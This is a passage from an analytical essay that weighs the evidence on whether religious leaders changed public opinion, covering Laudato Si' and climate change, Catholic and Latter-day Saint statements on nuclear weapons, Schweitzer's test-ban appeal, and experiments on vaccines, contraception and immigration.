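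0.40 × 0.23 ≈ 9%

The 23% includes people who hadn't been to church that month. Among Catholics who knew about the encyclical and had attended a service, the AP-NORC Center puts the share at 37%, three times the figure for other Christians. These percentages are probably based on fewer than 100 Catholics, so they could be off by ten points or more. Even 37% is low for a formal teaching letter in its first month, and it may overstate the true share, because people who had heard about the encyclical in church would be more likely to know about it.

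Bishops said even less about climate change. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke of Creighton University (2021) examined 12,077 columns that US bishops wrote for their dioceses' official publications. The columns ran from one year before *Laudato Si'* to four years after it, according to Inside Climate News' *Catholic Bishops in the US Largely Ignore the Pope's Concern*. The counts below come from Newswise's *U.S. Bishops Silent on Moral Issue of Climate Change, New Study Finds* and the researchers' account in Religion News Service's *Study* (2021).

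| Bishops' columns that | Number | Share of 12,077 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned climate change | 93 | 0.77% |
| Described it as real or currently happening | 56 | 0.46% |
| Described it as urgent | 29 | 0.24% |
| Named a particular climate policy | 9 | 0.07% |

The study covered 201 bishops, who wrote an average of about 60 columns each in five years, or one a month. Of these bishops, 74% never mentioned climate change in their columns, and 69% of the 171 dioceses published no column that did. If these mentions had been spread evenly, someone who read all of one bishop's columns would still have had less than an even chance of finding a mention of climate change.

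Bishops write mostly about religious matters, but the researchers report that they also discussed the politics of other issues, such as abortion. The low count for climate change therefore means more than it would if the bishops rarely discussed politics. Even when they wrote about *Laudato Si'*, they mentioned abortion as often as climate change, although Francis had mentioned climate change 24 times in it and abortion once.

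Danielsen and her colleagues found that this pattern was associated with conservative politics. They acknowledged in the National Catholic Reporter that they had not shown conservatism to be the main cause, and that bishops may have raised climate change in other ways. A bishop can also send instructions to priests or put solar panels on a school without writing a column about it.

Disbelief doesn't explain all of the silence. Boston College's *Climate silence* describes a survey of 1,600 American religious leaders in which nearly 90% of the Christian ones thought humans had at least some role in climate change, and 60% thought the role was major. Yet about half had never discussed the subject with their congregation. In Winston's *Where is the Catholic Church on Climate Change?*, the environmental editor of a Catholic newspaper describes frequent submissions from parishioners whose priests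 would not preach about the climate for fear of pushback. This account is anecdotal but plausible, since a priest with a divided parish has reason to choose another topic.

The researchers who surveyed religious leaders also told some churchgoers how widely Christian leaders accept human-caused climate change. They report in the National Catholic Reporter that these churchgoers became more likely to think that voting for a candidate who opposes climate action would be inconsistent with their church's values. This is promising evidence that religious leaders' views can influence people's moral judgments about climate change, but the information was about Christian leaders across the country. The researchers have yet to study what happens when people's own priests or ministers speak to them about it.

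By 2022 some priests were discussing climate change, but few Mass-goers heard much about it. Pew Research Center asked Catholics who went to Mass at least monthly how much they heard about it in sermons. Only 8% heard a great deal or quite a bit, 50% heard some or a little, and 41% heard nothing. "A little" could mean one sentence about caring for creation. Of all these Mass-goers, 36% heard at least something about climate change and said the sermons often or always expressed a duty to care for God's creation, and 23% said the same of support for action on climate change.

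Even priests who repeated the message would have reached a limited audience. Kramarek's team found that only 19% of Catholics went to Mass every week, and 29% went rarely or never. Regular preaching could therefore have sustained concern among committed churchgoers, but most Catholics would have needed to hear the message elsewhere.

### Did the 2023 letter help?

Francis repeated the message himself on October 4, 2023, in *Laudate Deum*, a follow-up letter that was blunter about people who denied climate change, including Catholics. A theologian quoted in the US bishops' conference article *With Laudato Si', Pope Francis firmly planted ecology into Catholic social teaching* said it was as if people had not sufficiently absorbed the first letter.

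We don't know whether the second letter raised concern, because no pollster appears to have asked Catholics the same questions just before and just after it. The closest is a Pew poll that ended on October 1, just before the letter, and provides only a baseline. In that poll, 55% of Catholics said that climate news made them motivated to do more. But 61% said it made them suspicious of the people and groups pushing for action, compared with 53% of all adults, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

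Pew may already have the data for a better test. Branch's *Majorities in all religious groups acknowledge Earth is warming, new survey shows* reports that Pew's most recent Religious Landscape Study surveyed 36,908 adults between July 17, 2023, and March 4, 2024. That sample should include several thousand Catholics, some of whom answered before *Laudate Deum* and some after. To help account for differences between early and late respondents, a researcher could compare the change among Catholics with the change among other Christians. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

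Kramarek and colleagues surveyed 1,342 Catholics in December 2023, about two months after the letter. Only 33% had heard of *Laudato Si'*, compared with 40% in July 2015. The drop doesn't prove that people had forgotten, because the 2015 question described the encyclical as a letter about global warming, which would have helped people who remembered the news but not the Latin title. Still, eight years of repetition do not seem to have made the encyclical widely known.

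Awareness was 52% among weekly Mass-goers and 15% among Catholics who rarely or never went. Weekly Mass-goers were also 10 points more likely to worry that climate change would harm them personally, even though they were 12 points more likely to be Republican. Their greater worry could be a lasting effect of the pope's message on the same group that Schonfeld and Winter-Levy singled out in 2015.

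There are two reasons to be careful with this survey, though. The share of men was 17 percentage points higher among weekly Mass-goers than among those who rarely or never went, which is odd because American women usually attend church more than men do. Also, 32% of all respondents said they had seen *Laudato Si'* affect their communities, nearly as many as had heard of it. So either almost everyone who had heard of the encyclical had noticed its effects nearby, or some respondents reported effects without having heard of it.

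The survey provides some evidence that most Catholics did not tire of the repeated message. On climate change, 58% thought the pope was doing about the right amount, 31% too little and 11% too much.

### Changes in institutions

Polls could miss lasting changes in what religious institutions do. If a diocese hires someone to run an environmental program or sells its shares in oil companies, that decision can stay in effect long after parishioners have forgotten the reason for it.

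Some Catholic institutions did change after 2015. Winston reports that the Archdiocese of Atlanta had a climate action plan by 2020 and that its archbishop contributes $100,000 a year to environmental work from his annual appeal. The archdiocese's current plan aims to cut energy and water use by 25%. About 70% of the 97 parishes in the Diocese of San Diego have solar panels. The response may have been larger outside the United States. Sojourners' *Defying Pope's Calls for Climate Action* reports that, since the encyclical, hundreds of Catholic institutions around the world have announced plans to sell their investments in oil, gas and coal.

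Most American dioceses did much less. By the encyclical's tenth anniversary in 2025, only 36 of 195 (18%) had joined the Laudato Si' Action Platform, a Vatican-affiliated program that helps institutions reduce their environmental impact. Only San Diego had divested from fossil fuels. The National Catholic Reporter complained in an editorial that the bishops' conference did not formally discuss *Laudato Si'* until 2024, although Winston counts two official discussions over the decade.

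It's also difficult to know how much of this activity Francis caused. USCCB (2025) lists ten years of projects by the bishops' conference and other national Catholic organizations, including the Catholic Climate Covenant, an advocacy network, but it doesn't show which ones would have happened anyway. Atlanta was consulting climate scientists before the encyclical came out, and solar panels became attractive to many building owners who had never read it. A fair test would compare Catholic dioceses with similar Protestant organizations before and after 2015, but no one appears to have done this.

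Institutional changes could sustain public concern by reminding parishioners of the issue, but few parishioners seem to have noticed them so far. When Kramarek's team asked Catholics whether they knew of any environmental justice projects by Catholic organizations or communities, 76% said no and 9% said yes.

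## Did religious and moral leaders change opinion on nuclear weapons?

In 1983, three decades before *Laudato Si'*, the American Catholic bishops published their own letter warning about nuclear weapons. Surveys taken a year later appear to show a much larger shift among Catholics than anything in the 2015 data. People also credit two earlier appeals with turning the public against nuclear weapons, one by leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in 1981 and one by the physician and theologian Albert Schweitzer in 1957. The evidence on all three is older and thinner than the evidence on the encyclical. As with the encyclical, the test is whether opinion moved more among the leader's followers than among similar people who had less reason to listen.

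### What the bishops wrote

On May 3, 1983, after considering drafts in June and November 1982, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops approved *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter, or formal teaching letter to Catholics. The bishops wrote that nobody may ever aim weapons at whole cities and their populations, and that keeping nuclear weapons to deter an attack was acceptable only as a step toward disarmament.

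The bishops also told readers that some statements in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) had more moral authority than others. Its moral principles were binding, but Catholics could disagree with how the bishops applied them to particular facts. The bishops volunteered this distinction, whereas Bush and Santorum later used a similar one against Pope Francis.

The Reagan administration responded while the bishops' letter was still a draft. According to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*, National Security Adviser William Clark, a Catholic layman, wrote an open letter agreeing with much of what the bishops said, but he was "especially troubled" that their draft ignored American proposals for steep cuts in nuclear arsenals. This public criticism was mild compared with what Francis faced.

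Many other people were arguing about nuclear weapons at the time. Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* notes that the bishops released their second draft, which called for a halt to new strategic weapons, just before the November 1982 elections. In those elections, eight of the nine states that voted on a nuclear freeze supported one. But opinion didn't move steadily toward the bishops' position. Reagan went on television in late 1982 to promote the MX missile, and in a Time poll taken shortly afterward, 56% of Americans thought that cutting his defense budget would not endanger the country, down from 66% in October.

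### The jump in 1984

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, compared Catholics with other Americans using the General Social Survey, a large national survey that questions a new sample each time. He found that opposition to weapons spending rose by 20% (apparently percentage points) among Catholics between 1983 and 1984. He published the result as "Why the Peace Pastoral Did Not Bomb."

In *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Wald examined whether the change was real and concluded that the letter had set off a "sharp but short-lived reaction against military spending" among Catholics. He admitted that the survey question was a poor match for the letter, since it asked about spending on "the military, armaments and defense" and not about nuclear weapons. The question also didn't measure concern, because someone who is terrified of nuclear war might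 want to spend more on defense.

The sample was also small. Roughly 1,500 people took the survey each year, but in 1984 the researchers split them into three groups of about 500 to test different wordings, and Greeley used only the group that heard the original question. If a quarter of that group was Catholic, his 1984 figure came from about 125 Catholics, and the margin of error for the change since 1983 would be about 10 points. A 20-point rise is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but the true rise could easily have been 12 points or 28.

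Wald enlarged the sample by adding people who were asked about "national defense" instead, because their answers matched those to the original wording. His percentages differed only slightly from Greeley's. Henry Kenski and William Lockwood, however, adjusted for other differences between Catholics and Protestants and found a significant gap only on the original wording. They concluded that the two groups held much the same views on defense spending and that the wording had produced the gap.

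Wald replied that the original question was better because it was more specific. He has a point, since a Catholic who agreed with the bishops could oppose "armaments" and still support "national defense." But if many Catholics had changed their minds, one would expect some sign of it in the other two groups.

Two of Wald's other findings make it more likely that the letter had some effect. First, its message was best received by Catholics with strong ties to the Church. This reversed the pattern in most earlier studies, which had found that more religious Catholics were more nationalistic, and it's hard to see why the freeze movement or the news would have caused that reversal. Second, Catholics' views on spending in other areas stayed about the same, so they had not simply become more liberal.

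### Was a 20-point rise plausible?

Four years after the letter came out, fewer than a third of Catholics told interviewers that they were familiar with it. Suppose that a third had heard of it by 1984 and that it influenced nobody else. To raise opposition by 20 points among all Catholics, it would have had to change the minds of

0.20 / 0.33 ≈ 60%

of those who had heard of it. That is about twelve times the effect of a typical op-ed or video in Coppock's experiments. Even if 60% of Catholics had heard of the letter, a third of them would have had to change their minds.

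Some people, though, probably knew about the letter in 1984 and had forgotten it by 1987. Wald also suggests that Catholics may have absorbed the bishops' ideas without knowing where they came from. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the letter's true effect was much smaller than 20 points, and chance in who was sampled may account for some of the difference.

However, the survey's timing could have hidden part of the effect. The survey takes place in the spring, so the 1983 interviews came before the final letter but after two drafts had made the news. If the drafts had already persuaded some Catholics, comparing 1983 with 1984 would miss that change.

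It's also unclear how much the bishops' authority mattered. Wald cites two studies, one of them an experiment, in which knowing that the message came from the bishops didn't affect how likely people were to accept it. That differs from Buckley's experiment, in which Francis's name made Catholics slightly more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. Perhaps the bishops got their arguments onto the news, and the arguments themselves persuaded people. In that case, committed Catholics may have changed their views more because they heard more about the letter, rather than because they were more obedient.

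Specialists were harder to persuade. *Bishops and Scholars*, a 1986 review, concluded that the letter had little effect on scholars and commentators who wrote about the ethics of deterrence. We would expect this if people rely on cues mostly when they know little about a subject.

### Why the effect faded

Catholics' additional opposition to military spending had disappeared by 1985. In a Gallup poll that year, they were 5 points more likely than Protestants to think the United States spent too much on defense, about the same gap as before the letter. Gallup used a different question and sample, so the poll can't show exactly when the effect ended. Because the jump appeared in one year's sample and was gone soon afterward, it could also have been a sampling fluke.

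The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann had predicted something like this before the bishops finished the letter, telling Time that its long-term effect would be minimal if it ended up in a file cabinet. But in 1988 the bishops claimed that the letter had inspired an "unprecedented process" of preaching, education and social action, as quoted in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense* (Bullert, 1989), a critical lecture at the Heritage Foundation.

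Parishioners had a different impression. In a survey of the Diocese of Richmond, only 10% had learned of the letter from the pulpit. In a national survey in 1989, 28% of Catholics said they had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament. This was the lowest figure for any of six political issues and about the same as among Protestants. More than 70% had heard from their clergy about abortion, homelessness and sexual behavior. One official said the bishops' conference had acted only as a clearinghouse for information and had given parishes no program for discussing the letter.

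A committed minority does seem to have taken the message seriously. In 1988, U.S. Catholic reported that readers who answered its survey felt as strongly about the use of nuclear weapons as about abortion. But people who subscribe to a Catholic magazine and answer its surveys are not typical Catholics, and many may have felt that way before 1983.

Catholics' opinions shifted more than those of a comparison group, at least on one question in one year. The bishops' letter probably made some Catholics more opposed to military spending for a year or two. The twenty-point figure is too uncertain to use in estimating how much other religious statements can change opinion.

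### The Latter-day Saints and the MX missile

On May 5, 1981, the First Presidency, the three men who led the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, publicly opposed basing the MX missile in Utah and Nevada. The Air Force planned to move 200 of these missiles, each with ten nuclear warheads, among 4,600 desert shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know where to aim.

Church President Spencer Kimball and his two counselors condemned the arms race in general and wrote that their forebears had settled the region to spread "the gospel of peace." According to Time's *Mormon leaders protest*, they did not present the statement as a divine revelation, and they also objected on local grounds, complaining that one part of the population would bear "a highly disproportionate share of the burden." Today in Mormon History's *40 years ago today* (2021) quotes a *New York Times* editorial that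 called the statement "an oddly selective summons to national morality."

About 70% of Utahns belonged to the church, and most Utahns favored a strong military, so the statement looks like a good test of whether a religious leader can turn followers against a position their side usually supports. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Latest from Mormon Land* (2021) credits the statement with helping to turn public opinion in Utah against the missile, and *When top LDS Church leaders say jump, do members really just respond* (2025) repeats the claim.

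Polls suggest that most Utahns had turned against the missile long before the statement. Deseret News (1980) commissioned a telephone poll of 400 Utahns in March 1980, fourteen months earlier. The table combines respondents who held a view strongly with those who held it somewhat.

| Utahns, March 1980 | Favor the MX plan | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.5% | 60.2% |
| Latter-day Saints | 31.6% | 61.4% |
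| Protestants | 28.6% | 65.7% |
| No religion | 17.1% | 71.5% |
| Republicans | 28.6% | 64.6% |
| Democrats | 44.9% | 44.9% |

Latter-day Saints were already about two to one against the plan. (The figures for Protestants and people with no religion appear to come from only about 35 people each, so the differences between religious groups mean little.)

Opposition also seems to have grown quickly without help from the First Presidency. In October 1979, 69% of Utahns said the plan did not personally bother them, and by February 1980, 55% opposed it. The polls asked different questions, so the shift may have been smaller than it looks.

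Utahns still supported military spending, and 72.5% of those in the March poll wanted the country to spend more on defense. In a separate poll of people living where the Air Force wanted to put the missiles, the most common objection was the influx of newcomers, followed by the use of land and water.

The party figures also weaken the idea that the First Presidency was speaking against its members' own side. The plan was that of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, and Utah's Republicans disliked it more than its Democrats did. By May 1981, Reagan was president and had not yet decided where to put the missile. Some Republicans might have come around to the plan if he had adopted it, and the statement may have made that less likely. In that case, the statement would have preserved existing opposition rather than changed people's minds.

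*The Orchid and the Missile*, a memoir by an ecologist who worked against the project for Utah's governor, gives a very different account. In it, most Latter-day Saints in the state's main population centers seemed to favor the missile at first, and the statement slowly made them more ambivalent. The poll is better evidence than one person's impressions, and *Time* also reported in May 1981 that opposition was already broad in both states. Still, opponents may well have felt isolated if the project's supporters were louder.

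Nobody seems to have published a poll of Utahns taken after the statement, so we can't say whether it increased their opposition further. Nevada would have been a good comparison, because it faced the same missiles but only 8% of its people were Latter-day Saints. Polling both states in April and again in June could have shown whether opposition grew more in Utah.

The statement may have had more influence on politicians. Today in Mormon History claims that Utah's senators, Orrin Hatch and Jake Garn, both members of the church, immediately went from ardently supporting the deployment to leading the fight against it. This seems overstated, at least for Garn, who had told the Deseret News a year earlier that he wanted an MX-type missile but that Carter's version of the base was "probably dead."

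In October 1981, after meeting with Garn and Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, Reagan shelved the plan. The church was one of many opponents by then. In *Activists Oppose Deployment of the MX Missile*, Schweikart (2021) lists ranchers, the Sierra Club and antinuclear groups among the others, and argues that the scheme had such serious strategic weaknesses that it would probably have failed even with unanimous public approval.

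In October 2025, some of the same activists asked the church's new president, Dallin Oaks, to condemn the Sentinel, a new nuclear missile that contractors are developing partly in Utah. He had not responded by mid-November. If he does speak, a poll taken beforehand would provide the evidence missing for 1981.

### Albert Schweitzer and nuclear tests

There is no useful polling on many moral appeals against nuclear weapons. Davidson (1983), for example, describes Pope John Paul II calling at Hiroshima for the "banishment of all nuclear weapons," but no pollster seems to have measured the effect. The evidence on Albert Schweitzer is slightly better. Schweitzer, a theologian who ran a hospital in Gabon, had won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1952. He held no church office that gave him authority over anyone, so his influence depended on his personal reputation.

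On April 23, 1957, Radio Oslo broadcast Albert Schweitzer's "Declaration of Conscience," which described the dangers of radiation from nuclear tests and called each further explosion "a catastrophe for the human race." Schweitzer explicitly sought to change public opinion. He argued that governments had failed to agree to end the tests because their own citizens were not asking them to.

*Blacklisting Schweitzer* (Wittner, 1995) reports that stations in about 50 countries carried the declaration and that some 225,000 Norwegians signed it. In the United States, no radio station broadcast it, and only one major magazine, the *Saturday Review*, printed it in full. A reply by Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission, who called the risks of testing "extremely small," got far more attention there. In Zaller's model, the declaration largely failed in the United States at the reception step,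 because few Americans heard it.

Polling from other countries is at best weak evidence that Schweitzer's broadcast changed opinion. In May and June 1958, Gallup found that people in a number of cities outside the United States favored a halt to American tests by 64% to 27%. But there is no matching poll from before the broadcast, and secret US government polls had already found overwhelming opposition to testing in several countries. It's also hard to say who counted as Schweitzer's followers, since he had no congregation to compare with everyone else.

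Other events could have contributed to the 64%. Adlai Stevenson called for an end to testing when he ran for president in 1956. According to the National Library of Medicine, the chemist Linus Pauling released an appeal by American scientists in June 1957 and gave the United Nations a petition from 9,235 scientists in January 1958. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was suspending its tests.

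The appeal doesn't seem to have damaged Schweitzer's standing with the public, although the *New York Daily News* accused him of repeating "stale Communist propaganda" and officials privately thought much the same. In Gallup's polls, Americans ranked him the fifth most admired man in the world in 1955 and the fourth in 1956. After the appeal and three more broadcasts in 1958, he rose to third and stayed there in 1959 and 1960.

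This is a better result than *Nature* got from endorsing Biden, but the two cases are not very comparable. Schweitzer criticized a policy rather than backing a candidate, and many of his American admirers may never have learned what he said. We also can't tell from his place on a list of admired men whether people trusted him on radiation.

Officials took the appeal seriously anyway. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, called it "a body blow to the testing program" that same spring. In August 1958, President Eisenhower told hardliners who wanted to keep testing that world opinion could be more powerful than nuclear weapons, and later that month he announced that American tests would stop at the end of October. Wittner thinks Schweitzer deserves some of the credit. He may, but the polls can't show whether he changed public opinion or mainly made officials more afraid of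 existing opposition.

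## When have religious cues worked on vaccines, contraception and immigration?

The evidence is better on vaccines, contraception and immigration than on nuclear weapons, because researchers have run randomized experiments or had lucky timing. Most of these studies measured what people intended to do or which policies they supported, and none measured concern about a technology. Still, they are the best evidence we have on when people follow religious cues.

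### A scientist who shares the audience's faith

In May and June 2021, Chu, Pink and Willer recruited 1,765 American Christians online for *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (2021). All were at least moderately religious and had not been vaccinated against COVID. Everyone saw a biography and a video of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, and read a short essay about doctors' support for the vaccines. Some participants, chosen at random, were also told that Collins and many other medical experts were religious. In the video these participants saw, Collins began by declaring his "trust in Jesus as the source of all truth."

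Learning that Collins was a Christian raised people's trust in him by 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. It raised their intention to get vaccinated by only 1.45 points, with an uncertainty range of about 0.2 to 2.7. Both effects were larger among more religious people, though the difference was only borderline significant for intentions. Chu's team measured both outcomes in the same survey and reported no follow-up, so we don't know whether the effects lasted or whether anyone got vaccinated as a result.

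The effect is small partly because both groups heard Collins recommend the vaccine. The 1.45 points measure only what shared faith added to his endorsement.

Chu's team also estimated that the religious cue worked by making people feel that Collins shared their values. By their calculation, this feeling raised vaccination intentions by 3.37 points, more than twice the total effect. Taken literally, the cue must also have lowered intentions in some other way by

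3.37 − 1.45 ≈ 1.9 points

That seems unlikely. A simpler explanation is that people already open to the vaccine were more inclined to think Collins shared their values, which would inflate the estimate. Shared values may well matter, but the experiment is much better evidence that the cue worked than that shared values were the reason.

Party cues seem to have had larger effects. Sophia Pink and colleagues studied 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021). Those who saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than those who saw a neutral message, and 7% higher than those who saw prominent Democrats endorse it. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated, which is one of the clearer cases of backlash against a messenger.

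Party probably mattered more than religion for this audience, but by less than a factor of four. If those percentages are points on a 100-point scale, the Republican endorsement had about four times the effect of Collins's faith. But Pink's neutral group saw no endorsement, so her 5.7% includes the effect of the recommendation itself, which Chu's 1.45 points exclude.

### A bishop, a senator and a doctor

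In *The Messenger Matters*, Viskupič and Wiltse (2022) tested a message from an actual religious leader. In April 2021 they surveyed 709 unvaccinated registered voters in South Dakota. Three groups read the same message recommending vaccination, attributed to John Thune, a Republican senator; Constanze Hagmaier, a Lutheran bishop; or the president of the state medical association. A control group read about a local hockey team. The table shows average interest in getting vaccinated after reading, on a scale from 1 to 5.

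| Unvaccinated South Dakotans | Hockey team | Senator | Bishop | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (596 answers) | 1.86 | 1.77 | 2.32 | 1.97 |
| Evangelicals (230) | 1.39 | 1.79 | 2.08 | 1.81 |
| Republicans (346) | 1.66 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| Independents (210) | 1.99 | 2.08 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Democrats (35) | 2.73 | 1.76 | 4.27 | 3.95 |

The bishop's message raised interest by 0.46 of a point, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. That is twice the effect of the Republican endorsement in Pink's experiment. Viskupič and Wiltse concluded that religious leaders are more effective than other messengers.

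This result is shakier than it looks. The margin of error on the 0.46 runs from almost zero to about 0.9, and the difference between the bishop and the doctor is not statistically significant. The effects within the parties are also hard to reconcile with the total. The bishop raised interest by 0.15 among Republicans, lowered it by 0.17 among independents and raised it by 1.54 among Democrats. Counting each person equally, the average is

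(346 × 0.15 − 210 × 0.17 + 35 × 1.54) / 591 ≈ 0.12

The published figure of 0.46 seems to depend heavily on the statistical weights. These adjusted the sample by party, among other things, and probably gave the few Democrats more influence on the result. Only about nine Democrats would have read the bishop's message.

The result for evangelicals is more interesting because public health officials were struggling to reach them. Their interest rose by 0.69 after the bishop's message, but it also rose by about 0.4 after the senator's and the doctor's. Either evangelicals responded to the recommendation whoever made it, or the 60 or so evangelicals in the control group were by chance unusually opposed to vaccination. Zhou's climate experiment also compared every message with one small control group, so an unusual control group could also explain why every message failed there.

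People didn't need to like the messenger much. Supplementary figures for *The Messenger Matters* show that, on a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the bishop's denomination an average of 41, the senator 47 and the medical association 56. The senator's failure doesn't contradict Pink's finding about Republican endorsements, because the South Dakota groups were too small to rule out an effect of that size.

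Neither vaccine experiment included an opposing message, which churchgoers often did hear. In a study described in the University of Notre Dame's *Only 5 percent of religious Americans report hearing solely anti-COVID-19 vaccine messaging*, the sociologist Kraig Beyerlein found that 30% of American congregants heard only encouragement to get vaccinated from their faith leaders or fellow members, and about a third heard both encouragement and discouragement. A bishop's endorsement would probably have had less effect on people who heard both than it did in a survey.

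### The pope in Brazil

The vaccine experiments measured only intentions. The most striking evidence on behavior comes from Pope John Paul II's ten-day visit to Brazil in October 1991. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a program that asks women around the world about childbearing, happened to be interviewing women in Brazil between September and December. Bassi and Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion*, could therefore compare women interviewed before the visit with women interviewed during or after it.

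Women's intentions to use contraception fell by more than 40% from their level before the visit. (If half of women had intended to use it before, fewer than 30% would have afterwards.) The frequency of unprotected sex rose by 30%. Using later surveys, Bassi and Rasul found that births rose nine months after the visit, making that cohort of babies 1.6% larger.

The rise in births makes the other results more believable, because it can't be explained by women telling interviewers what they think the pope would like to hear. It also suggests that the moral channel can work without the factual one. Bassi and Rasul call the pope's message "non-informative," meaning that he tried to persuade Brazilians without giving them new facts. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found no sign that the moral channel affected policy views in 2015, but Catholics are more used to taking moral instruction from a pope on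 contraception.

The content of the speeches may have mattered too. According to AEA's *The power of Papal persuasion* (2017), John Paul II used the words "marriage" and "children" more than twice as often in 1991 as he had in Brazil in 1980, and he spoke about abortion, contraceptives and sterilization for the first time in the two sets of speeches. But a count of his 32 speeches from 1991 found only ten references to those three subjects in about 48,000 words, so a woman who followed the visit on television might have noticed his general enthusiasm for families more than a ban on contraception.

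The effect did not last. Surveys from 1996 and 2006 showed that Brazilian women ended up with as many children as they would have had without the visit. Some couples seem to have had a child earlier than planned.

### Did other papal visits do the same?

The count of the pope's words comes from Iyer, Lopez de mesa Moyano and Moorthy (2024), in *Religion and Demography*, who studied 16 of his visits to 13 Latin American countries between 1979 and 1996. They also tried to reproduce the Brazilian result. Their estimate was 0.216, close to the original 0.237, but it was significant only at the looser .10 level. They could not obtain exactly the same sample, even after contacting Bassi and Rasul.

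An estimate of 0.237 means a woman was about 27% more likely to conceive in the month of the visit than otherwise. Spread over a year, that adds roughly 27 / 12 ≈ 2% to births, which is consistent with the published 1.6%.

Brazil was unusual. The chance of conceiving rose in the month of a papal visit in only four of the 16 cases, and none of those increases was statistically significant in Iyer's main analysis. The chance fell significantly in Ecuador, El Salvador, Haiti and Nicaragua, perhaps because people were busy traveling to see the pope.

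Iyer and her colleagues report that conceptions rose in the years after 15 of the 16 papal visits. A woman's monthly chance of conceiving, usually about 1.5%, rose by an average of 0.43 percentage points. An increase of more than a quarter, lasting for years, is hard to believe in a region where fertility was falling quickly. Their method may have produced much of it. The rise was largest among women who had no children when the pope arrived. But those women had, by definition, almost no conceptions on record before the visit, so any child they had later would count as an increase.

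A better comparison is between women in the regions the pope visited and women elsewhere in the same countries. After a visit, the monthly chance of conceiving rose by 0.036 percentage points more in the visited regions, a modest effect equal to about 2% of the usual rate.

Iyer's team also found larger long-term increases after visits in which the pope talked more about marriage, or about abortion and contraception. This fits the idea that specific messages work better. However, the speeches differed only from visit to visit, so this comparison really has 16 cases, while the published margins of error treat it as if it had 133,000 women. The increases were larger among non-Catholics than Catholics as well, which is odd if the pope's authority caused them. (Perhaps Catholics were already doing what he asked.)

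*Papal visits and abortions* (Farina and Pathania, 2019) used official records to study 129 papal visits to Italian provinces between 1979 and 2012. Abortions fell by 10% to 20%, starting in the third month after a visit and continuing until about the fourteenth. The fall was larger when the pope had mentioned abortion. Most experiments would lead us to expect a much shorter effect from one visit, although these visits dominated the local news and also raised church attendance.

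If the same number of women had become pregnant and fewer had had abortions, births should have risen by about 3.7%. Births did not clearly rise, and Farina and Pathania can rule out an increase of more than about 1.2%. They infer that couples had fewer unintended pregnancies because they either abstained or used more contraception. If they used more contraception, the pope's condemnation of abortion changed some Italians' behavior in a way he also condemned.

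### Evangelical leaders and immigration

Contraception has rarely divided Catholics by party the way climate change divides Americans. Immigration is a harder test of religious leaders' influence. White evangelicals are mostly Republican, but in 2012 evangelical groups and leaders formed the Evangelical Immigration Table to campaign for reforms that most Republicans opposed. In 2013 it bought radio ads featuring pastors in 16 states.

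In *How far does social group influence reach?*, Margolis (2018) studied the campaign with a panel survey and an experiment. The Christian Post's *Evangelical Ads Changed Attitudes on Immigration, Study Finds* gives figures from a version she presented in 2014. The panel consisted of 2,000 adults surveyed in February 2013, September 2013 and February 2014. Opposition to a path to legal status for unauthorized immigrants fell from 62% to 55% to 50% among white evangelical Republicans, while other Republicans became more opposed.

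Margolis also compared states with and without the ads. Among white evangelicals, opposition fell from 62% to 47% in states with the ads and stayed at 50% in the others. This is a much better comparison than anyone has for *Laudato Si'*, because both groups were evangelical and were exposed to the same national news.

A 15-point fall is still too large to credit entirely to radio ads. Even if half of the white evangelicals in those states heard an ad, 30% of those listeners would have had to drop their opposition, about six times the effect of a typical op-ed or video. The organizers did not choose the states at random, and opposition there started 12 points higher than elsewhere, so some of the fall may have been opposition returning to normal after an unusually high first reading.

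The experiment is better evidence that religion itself mattered. Margolis randomly assigned 1,000 people to hear one of the ads, the same ad without its religious language, or no ad. Born-again Christians and people who read the Bible literally supported reform more after hearing the religious version than after hearing the secular version or no ad. The secular ad made the same case for reform, so the religious language must have increased their support.

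The message does not seem to have reached people through their own clergy. In early 2014, Paul Djupe and Brian Calfano surveyed clergy in five denominations (Djupe 2017). Only 5.5% of the nearly 400 who answered had heard of the campaign, and the figure was no higher in the states with radio ads. Most of the denominations were not evangelical, and very few of the clergy contacted replied, though those who answer a survey about immigration should be more aware of the campaign than most. Over 30% had taken some political action on immigration anyway, and many used similar religious arguments without knowing about the campaign.

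PsyPost's *Emphasizing Jesus's teachings shifts white evangelicals' attitudes away from Republican anti-refugee positions* describes a later experiment in which a message based on Christian values made white evangelical Republicans more favorable to refugees and to admitting them. Attributing the message to an evangelical source did not significantly increase its effect. The message also did not change views on government help for refugees already in the country. The content of a Christian argument may therefore matter more than its source, and the argument may not work when it would commit people to spending money.

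Religious arguments also don't persuade all churchgoers equally. LSE's *Praying for both teams* describes research in which appeals to religious compassion improved liberals' attitudes toward immigrants more than those of devout conservatives.

The House never passed the reform, and there is no sign that the 2013 campaign protected evangelicals from later opposing arguments. By early 2024, evangelicals had become more likely to see immigrants as a threat and an economic drain, although most still favored reform, according to Christianity Today's *More Evangelicals See Immigrants as a Threat and Economic Drain* (2024). The survey behind that article did not follow the people Margolis studied, and a decade of campaigning by Donald Trump came in between.

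### How the leader reached the view

Evangelical leaders have also urged action on climate change, starting with a statement in 2004 that Djupe calls brave. This was difficult because white evangelical Protestants are the most skeptical major religious group in the United States on the subject, as Veldman, Wald and colleagues point out. Djupe and Gwiasda (2010) tested this kind of appeal in an experiment, reported in *Evangelizing the environment*, and found that listeners' responses depended partly on how a leader was said to have reached his position. Djupe later summarized earlier research as showing that such appeals could change "at least a few minds."

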